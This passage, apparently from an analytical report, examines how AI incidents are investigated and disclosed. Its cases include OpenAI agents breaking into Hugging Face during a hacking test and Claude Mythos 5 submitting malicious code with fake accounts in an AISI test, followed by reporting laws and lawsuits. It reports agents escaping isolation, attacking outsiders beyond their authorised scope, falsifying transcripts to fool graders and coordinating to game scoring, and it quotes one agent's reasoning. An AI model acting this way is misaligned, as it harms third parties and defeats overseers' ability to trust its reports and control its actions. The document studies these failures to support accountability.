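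This test didn't involve a language model, and the final score on the task never changed, so the test doesn't show how often the problem would spoil a real investigation. It is still a reason for investigators to compare their replays with the original run as well as with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to publish how often the replays match the original. When an exact match is impossible, as it may be for a model on a company's servers, investigators can check whether repeated runs produce the same range of behaviour.

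Testing agents one at a time can miss their effects when several work together. *HANSARD* (2026) measures an agent's effect as the drop in the probability of harm when the investigator removes that agent and lets the others carry on. If two agents both have the password to a server, removing either one may change nothing, because the other can still get in. An investigator who tested them only one at a time would wrongly clear them both, while removing them together would reveal the effect.

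## Outside investigations carried out with the company's consent

Outsiders usually see a developer's records only if the developer agrees. Two incidents in July 2026 show how much outsiders can learn when it does. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). More than one party investigated each incident and published its findings, so readers can compare the accounts.

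In both incidents, the testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and the agents then attacked people and companies that nobody had told them to attack. Both were system failures, and neither involved a jailbreak. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI said that agents can "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope" without anyone deliberately misusing them.

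### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI later reported that between 10 and 13 July they used Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public, and an internal research model trained to be very persistent, which carried out most of the activity.

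Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they told Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

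The victim and the company that ran the attacking agents each collected evidence before knowing what the other had, so neither could have shaped its evidence to fit the other's. They agree on who carried out the attack, even though the company that ran the agents had every reason to hope someone else was responsible. Attribution is rarely this strong. Nobody seems to have published this kind of comparison for GTG-1002.

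Later agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence. Agentpedia, a small website that compared their statements as of 22 July, found that they did not yet fully agree on how the agents got in. Hugging Face published a 23-page report the following week, but OpenAI had contributed to it (Fortune, 2026). Their collaboration probably made the report more accurate, but readers can't treat it as a separate account.

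By late July, OpenAI and Hugging Face had described about 17,600 actions over five days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. As the victim, Hugging Face could count the actions on its servers, but it could not tell how many agents were behind them or what the agents were trying to achieve. Many early reports described a single agent, and only OpenAI's internal records could correct them.

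### METR's six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers study those records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

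The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. Some agents coordinated the others, assigned jobs and, when agents were running out of time, persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

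OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had just proposed in a call for independent investigations, which The Decoder reported. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The terms did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, how far the security breach went, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how it had arisen in training.

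OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts and part of the message board, and by the end of the visit it had supplied about 285 transcripts and the full board. OpenAI's staff had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers tested how complete the set was by looking for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

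OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and found a likely author for six more. They concluded that they now had transcripts from the vast majority of the agents involved.

The researchers discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts used as evidence, making it look as if a command had produced a result that it had not. They would have missed this if the review had ended after two days.

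Even with more time, the researchers could not read everything. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading and checked what they could. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no outright lies from Sol but were not confident that they would have caught them.

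### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside researchers describe the agents' aim differently. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they hardly needed to steal answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag the wrong way, and they wanted to fool it. (OpenAI was not using such a grader. They could have submitted the flags and passed.)

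The researchers also had Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' recorded attempts. It rated the scoring system as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or recorded attempts for about 30%. The labels alone would not settle the matter, because nobody had time to check them carefully and the motives overlap. A recorded attempt, for example, might reveal both an answer and how it was graded. The agents already had the flags, which is better evidence that METR's reading is right, at least for most of them.

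A more serious conflict concerns the transcripts. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts at manipulation it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false results in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI had given them, about 7%. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders use a different record, but the researchers guessed that a grader would have read the same transcripts they had. They had no chance to ask OpenAI about this because they did not see its report before it came out.

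The researchers found only small, obvious test forgeries and said they might have missed a subtler one. Hugging Face's server logs would offer a partial check. The message board could also have been altered, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much, but could not rule this out.

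The two accounts support each other on the role of the test. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40% of its target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task could do little except give up or cheat, and these agents rarely gave up.

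OpenAI called the incident an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its own report gives reasons to doubt this. The scale of the July attack may have been unusual, but agents had been leaving one another notes in the same software since May, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. METR's researchers could not examine OpenAI's claim because the company's terms barred them from asking whether there was a wider pattern.

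The terms also left OpenAI's defence of its products unchecked. The company reported that its usual instructions and software for customers can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But it called the experiments preliminary, and "can" suggests a best case. It did not name the model when it gave the figure, and it had locked away the one that did most of the damage. Wijk and colleagues thought the safety classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they had not tested this.

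### Did OpenAI play the incident down or up?

The complaint that OpenAI played the incident down is strongest on who noticed what, and when. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI wrote in its July announcement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity, that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its own systems, and that the two companies had then made contact. Each part is true, but a reader could easily think that OpenAI had noticed first, or at about the same time as Hugging Face. Three days later, Reuters cited sources saying that OpenAI had not noticed for a week, under a headline listed in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*.

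The dates in OpenAI's August report confirm Reuters's account. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came on the 19th, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI also disclosed earlier warnings. On 27 June a tool flagged the agents' activity on OpenAI's internal network, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July investigators found that somebody or something had taken over the shared software, yet testing resumed on the 7th. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. These admissions are easy to believe because they make the company look worse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still listed things that OpenAI had not disclosed.

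Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether that summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. This seems unlikely because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI had linked its own agents to it. Staging the attack would also have required Hugging Face's help, and California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

A better version of the complaint concerns how people describe the event. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that 17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI. He wants to separate what the models did from what the system around them permitted and from what Hugging Face confirmed. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". That may be correct, but it makes the models sound formidable and draws some attention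 away from the staff who restarted the test. Neither description changes the facts that Hugging Face and OpenAI both confirmed.

### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

AISI, part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Staff then reviewed 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to the institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The actions occurred in 10 of the attempts. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned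 Behavior During Testing*.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not, and AISI knows of no harm from any of the 19 actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the severity was greater than AISI had expected.

AISI disclosed all this on 4 August, a week after the discovery. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. There is a good reason for this, since a test with every safeguard on would measure the safeguards, and officials also need to know what a criminal could do with a stolen or jailbroken model. But according to Out-Law, AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, including the disabled safeguards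 and the internet access. Nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

### The model or the test?

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. They had opposite incentives, because AISI would look better if the model was at fault and Anthropic would look better if the test was.

AISI and Anthropic both accepted some of the blame. Bot Mutiny quotes AISI as conceding that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had already attributed that summer's incidents to poor operational security and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

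Differences between models also suggest that the test cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate of 9 in 43 runs, or about 21%, for Mythos 5. If those 43 are among AISI's 122, the other models together had one such run in 79, under broadly similar conditions. However, a less capable model might have the same tendency but not get far enough to act on it, and the runs may not have been evenly divided between the two challenges.

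AISI examined the question more directly by replaying the evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it with simulated people in place of real ones and observed how Mythos 5 and models from several developers behaved. They also asked the models about the scope of the task. In one variation, they told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI (2026) reported in a post on the findings that the attack rate did not fall.

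This weakens the idea that Mythos 5 attacked mainly because it lacked information. Clearer rules might still have helped, because telling a model that someone is real is different from forbidding it to contact anyone outside the test. The model also could not have reached the maintainer without an internet connection, so its behaviour and AISI's choices were both necessary for the incident.

AISI does not sell models, but its independence is limited because it was investigating its own test and decided which runs to examine and what to publish. It also needs developers' cooperation to test versions of their models without the usual safeguards, so it has reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic benefits from AISI's testing too, and cited it in June as evidence that Fable 5 was safe. The two organisations therefore had opposing interests over who was to blame, but both had an interest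 in the testing continuing. Their agreement on the facts of the attack is fairly convincing for that reason, but any agreement that such tests are worth the risk would be less so. Anthropic said in August that it also planned an independent review by METR.

### A model's explanation as evidence

Current models write out reasoning before they act, and both investigations relied on that reasoning. One agent at OpenAI wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is hard to read as an innocent misunderstanding of the task.

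The agents' reasoning is more believable because they do not seem to have written it for an audience. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to falsify their reasoning, and one wrote that its thoughts might not be logged. A model that expected people to read its reasoning might write something more flattering.

The reason a model writes down may not be what caused it to act. In the original incident and in the replays, Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it attacked because of that conclusion, the incident was mainly a mistake about the facts. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the justifications it gave were invalid, and that it attacked just as often when they told it the target was real. This makes the conclusion look more like an excuse than a reason, though the model may not have believed what they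 told it.

The people in the replays really were simulated, so a model that said so would be right, even though the same statement was false in July. The researchers partly addressed this by examining how the model reached its conclusion. If the model relies on something that proves nothing about whether a person is real, its reasoning is bad even when its conclusion is true. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

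Questioning a model afterwards provides a different kind of evidence. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that the attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situations. Its answers show that it could recognise the harm when someone drew attention to it, but not what it had concluded during the task, because a direct question can prompt a judgement that the model never made while working. Unlike a human witness, who might remember the event, a model questioned in a new conversation has only the information the questioner provides.

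The same difficulty affects good behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More replays of the same kind would not settle this. Investigators would need a test that the models don't recognise, or a way to vary how strongly a model suspects it is being tested while keeping everything else the same.

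### What the companies' consent cost

OpenAI has a good case that it did more than it had to. It brought in outsiders eight days after its first announcement, while its own investigation was still going on. It gave them unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back when they said the evidence was incomplete. Nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth. An outsider working only from Hugging Face's logs could not have found the message board. A company can also reasonably want to check a draft, because training methods are valuable secrets and details of security flaws can help the next attacker.

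OpenAI decided what the outside researchers could find out. On 3 August they asked for broader data and said they could go ahead without it if they described the gap. OpenAI first chose to go ahead without the data, because collecting it would take time, but changed its mind on 12 August. The researchers could recommend a third visit but not require one. They had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could replay the attack to test what had caused it.

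OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. The researchers state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful because it shows whether the researchers were satisfied with the redactions, but readers cannot see what is missing and still have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important.

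That makes the choice of reviewer matter more. OpenAI picked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour and the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its other key findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers and does not seem to have published its own report. METR did publish one. Even a reviewer who refuses a fee can depend on the developer for future invitations. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

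Preparing for an outside review can uncover evidence that a company's own search missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had got into real systems without permission. In August, while assembling transcripts to show METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company had already published its first count, and might not have looked again if it had not promised to show METR the evidence.

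## Evidence obtained through reporting laws, inquiries and courts

METR's researchers saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The law can take away some of a company's choice about what to disclose in three ways, all of which have large gaps. It can require a developer to report an incident, let officials demand documents, and let victims sue and ask a judge to order the company to hand over its records.

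### Who has to report what

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents caused by those systems to the national authority where they happened. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help run an electricity grid. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but that year the EU adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk and what their developers must do. Most of those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as toys and lifts start on 2 August 2028. Until those rules start, Article 73 applies to almost nothing. The amendments also postponed the duty to keep a system's logs for at least six months, and the lack of those logs may hinder investigators more than the lack of reports.

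Article 55 of the Act sets separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the reports and lists what they should contain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

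California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but later amendments brought it closer to California's law and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same harms, plus serious security breaches such as theft of the model's weights | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Much the same as California |
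| Deadline | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Contents | The incident and its link to the system, then the developer's own investigation and fixes | Under the code: the chain of events, inputs, outputs, and safeguards that failed or that someone got around | Date, why it qualifies, a short plain description, whether it came from internal use | Much the same as California |
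| Who sees it | National authority | The Commission's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to investigate | Documents, data and sometimes source code; logs once the postponed rules start | The Commission can demand documents, test the model and impose fines | None for the emergency office; the attorney general can sue, and can issue subpoenas under other laws | The attorney general can sue |

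The European code comes closest to covering what people dispute after an incident, because a developer that follows it must describe any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. By contrast, a report in California can be a few lines long.

The events that developers must report in California are also rare:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
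- a catastrophic risk, such as help with a biological weapon, actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the clause on deception seems likely to apply. The agents falsified records of their actions while taking a test of hacking, not of honesty, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI filed a report, the public might not know, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm, such as the one Amazon reported in Fable 5, would probably not need reporting under any of the four regimes.

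The deadlines also depend on when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never checks its records may have nothing to report.

### The Medicare portal breach

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, runs a web portal for Medicare statistics. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into this portal. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. This was a system failure, because the agent's task was research.

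Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November after a senator asked for them. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, at 2:42 a.m. eastern Australian time, it emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

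According to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

OpenAI and the government largely agree about what the agent did. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to make the server follow instructions without a password, then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports the government's account that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports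 Albanese's statement that officials did not believe at that stage that it had obtained any personal information. OpenAI had notified the agency of a "security vulnerability", while the government announced a hack, and both descriptions are fair because the model found a flaw and then used it.

The late notice made these accounts harder to check. In the 83 days between the break-in and the email, a server could have overwritten its logs, and other intruders could have used the same flaw. Services Australia could confirm in September that the flaw was still there, but it needed records from June to check what the agent had done then. The longer a victim waits to hear about an intrusion, the more likely it is that only the party responsible still has records of it. OpenAI offered to supply supporting evidence, and its record of the agent's commands may well be better than anything the portal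 kept, but OpenAI was also responsible for the agent.

A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay, because up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI documented the incident and 29 passed afterwards. If the clock had started on 12 August, California's 15-day limit would have produced a report by 27 August and New York's 72-hour limit by 15 August. Both dates would have been an improvement, but still long after June. However, neither law would have required a report, since the breach injured nobody and does not seem to have involved deceiving OpenAI.

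OpenAI can fairly say that it found the breach by searching its own records, told the agency and offered to brief its staff. The email's odd hour was mid-morning in San Francisco. The government can reply that OpenAI had known for four weeks that its software had broken into a health agency, and should have telephoned somebody instead of relying on an inbox that staff check once a day. But the government was mostly responsible for the further delay before the prime minister's office heard.

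The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Hollingworth reported that the agent might also have compromised three other government systems. The documents released in November are government papers, so they show in detail what officials knew and when, but anything in them about OpenAI's internal review presumably came from OpenAI.

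### The senators' letters and California's lawsuit

On 10 September, the same day as OpenAI's email to Services Australia, two US senators asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack. Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an investigation and wrote to Altman for details of that incident and others like it. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess the safety of OpenAI's models. In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and pointed to the report the company had already published, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The senators' requests had no legal force, unlike a subpoena, which a congressional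 committee can issue to compel documents or testimony.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on 30 September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that this came a day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own probe of several developers.

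Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. He also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Everything in the complaint remains an allegation until OpenAI admits it or the state proves it.

The complaint's most informative allegation is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, the state's inquiry uncovered more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about. The figure is easier to check than the rest of the complaint because the complaint attributes it to OpenAI, and OpenAI's press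 statement did not dispute it. But the two totals may not count the same thing. A company answering a broad legal demand might include every case of an agent opening a forbidden file, then leave most of those cases out of a public list.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the complaint, which describes the answers to the subpoena as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI says in a statement that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major lab has.

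As this dispute shows, the recipient of a subpoena can object or hand over very little, and the state then has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. In a lawsuit, the state has more ways to demand evidence, and a judge is already in charge of the case.

The evidence that emerges from Bonta's case could matter more than the penalties, which may be small. Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation, and Bonta also wants repayment of any improper gains and orders that would change how OpenAI works.

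A court could also clear up smaller conflicts. OpenAI said the July incident had not affected customer data, but Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant its own customers.

An accusation is not necessarily better supported because several states make it. In October, eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI over a range of alleged offences. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight states share the same lawyers and that the complaints contain large identical passages. The complaints should therefore not be counted as eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion.

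### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the word "misuse"

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking help, assisted with a suicide note and advised him on a method, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. They also accuse the company of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and tendency to flatter.

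OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms of use, which forbid using it for self-harm and require under-18s to have a parent's consent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get round its warnings. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that OpenAI cited messages in which he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was finding fault with everyone else, including Adam.

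Unlike most people harmed in an AI incident, the Raines could base their complaint on the conversations with the AI, and both sides now quote from them. OpenAI objected that the family had used "selective portions", according to PC Gamer, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in an update to its statement on the case.

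The transcripts should establish what Adam and ChatGPT each wrote. They could easily confirm both the 100 referrals and the help with a note, since one long set of conversations can contain both. They cannot show what he would have done without ChatGPT. His messages about reaching out to other people are evidence only that he wrote them, so the lawyers would have to ask those people what happened.

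Misuse is a more complicated defence in court than in a press statement. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Adam had got past some refusals with a pretext that ChatGPT itself had suggested. If the transcripts confirm this, he bypassed a safeguard with the system's help. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. A distressed teenager hiding his intentions falls well short of that standard. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury can still divide the fault and reduce the damages, so it could find both that Adam misused ChatGPT and that the safeguards were defective.

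Those rules apply to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. If the judge agrees, the families will have to prove that OpenAI was negligent, which is harder than proving that its product had a defect. The ruling could also change what evidence the jury hears. In California, lawyers cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court has allowed such evidence in claims of strict product liability.

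No jury has yet decided which account of Adam's death is right. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined the case with other lawsuits so that shared discovery and legal questions could be handled together. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while others counted 12. All of them were then on hold until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that by 1 December there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, and that whether ChatGPT is a product remained a central question.

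### Discovery, experts and the standard of proof

Before an American civil trial, a process called discovery lets each side demand relevant documents and written answers from the other and question witnesses under oath. In a case like the Raines', it could produce the safety classifier's decisions on Adam's messages, the tests OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-4o, and staff emails about the launch date. Outsiders can seldom get these any other way.

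A court can act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. At a hearing the following week, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

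Courts can also stop a company from deleting evidence. A party that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records, whatever its usual retention period. In a 2025 copyright case, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. But a court order cannot recover logs that a company deleted before anyone knew of the incident.

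Jurors usually need experts to interpret such records. In federal courts, Rule 702 allows an expert's opinion only if the side offering it shows that the opinion probably rests on enough facts and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested a method and how often it gives wrong answers. California's state courts have broadly similar rules. An expert who had replayed a conversation 100 times would therefore have to explain whether the model and settings matched the originals. This is another reason to publish match rates as Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest.

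In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to prove its claims by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not. A probability of 51% is enough, though American intelligence analysts would rate that as only a "roughly even chance" on their scale.

The standard also applies to each part of a claim separately. Suppose jurors think it 60% likely that ChatGPT's safeguards were defective, and 60% likely that such a defect contributed to a death. The family has proved both points, but if the points are independent, the chance that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Courts accept this because they have to decide who bears a loss even when the evidence is poor. A verdict against a developer is therefore weaker proof of what happened than headlines will make it seem, and if the developer wins, that does not show that its safeguards worked.

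Federal judges have also considered a new rule for machine-generated evidence. When METR's researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents, it did work that a human expert might do, but no lawyer could cross-examine it. Under the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, if a party offered such an analysis without an expert witness, the judge would apply the same reliability test as for an expert. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force and, if adopted, could not take effect before December 2027 under the normal timetable.

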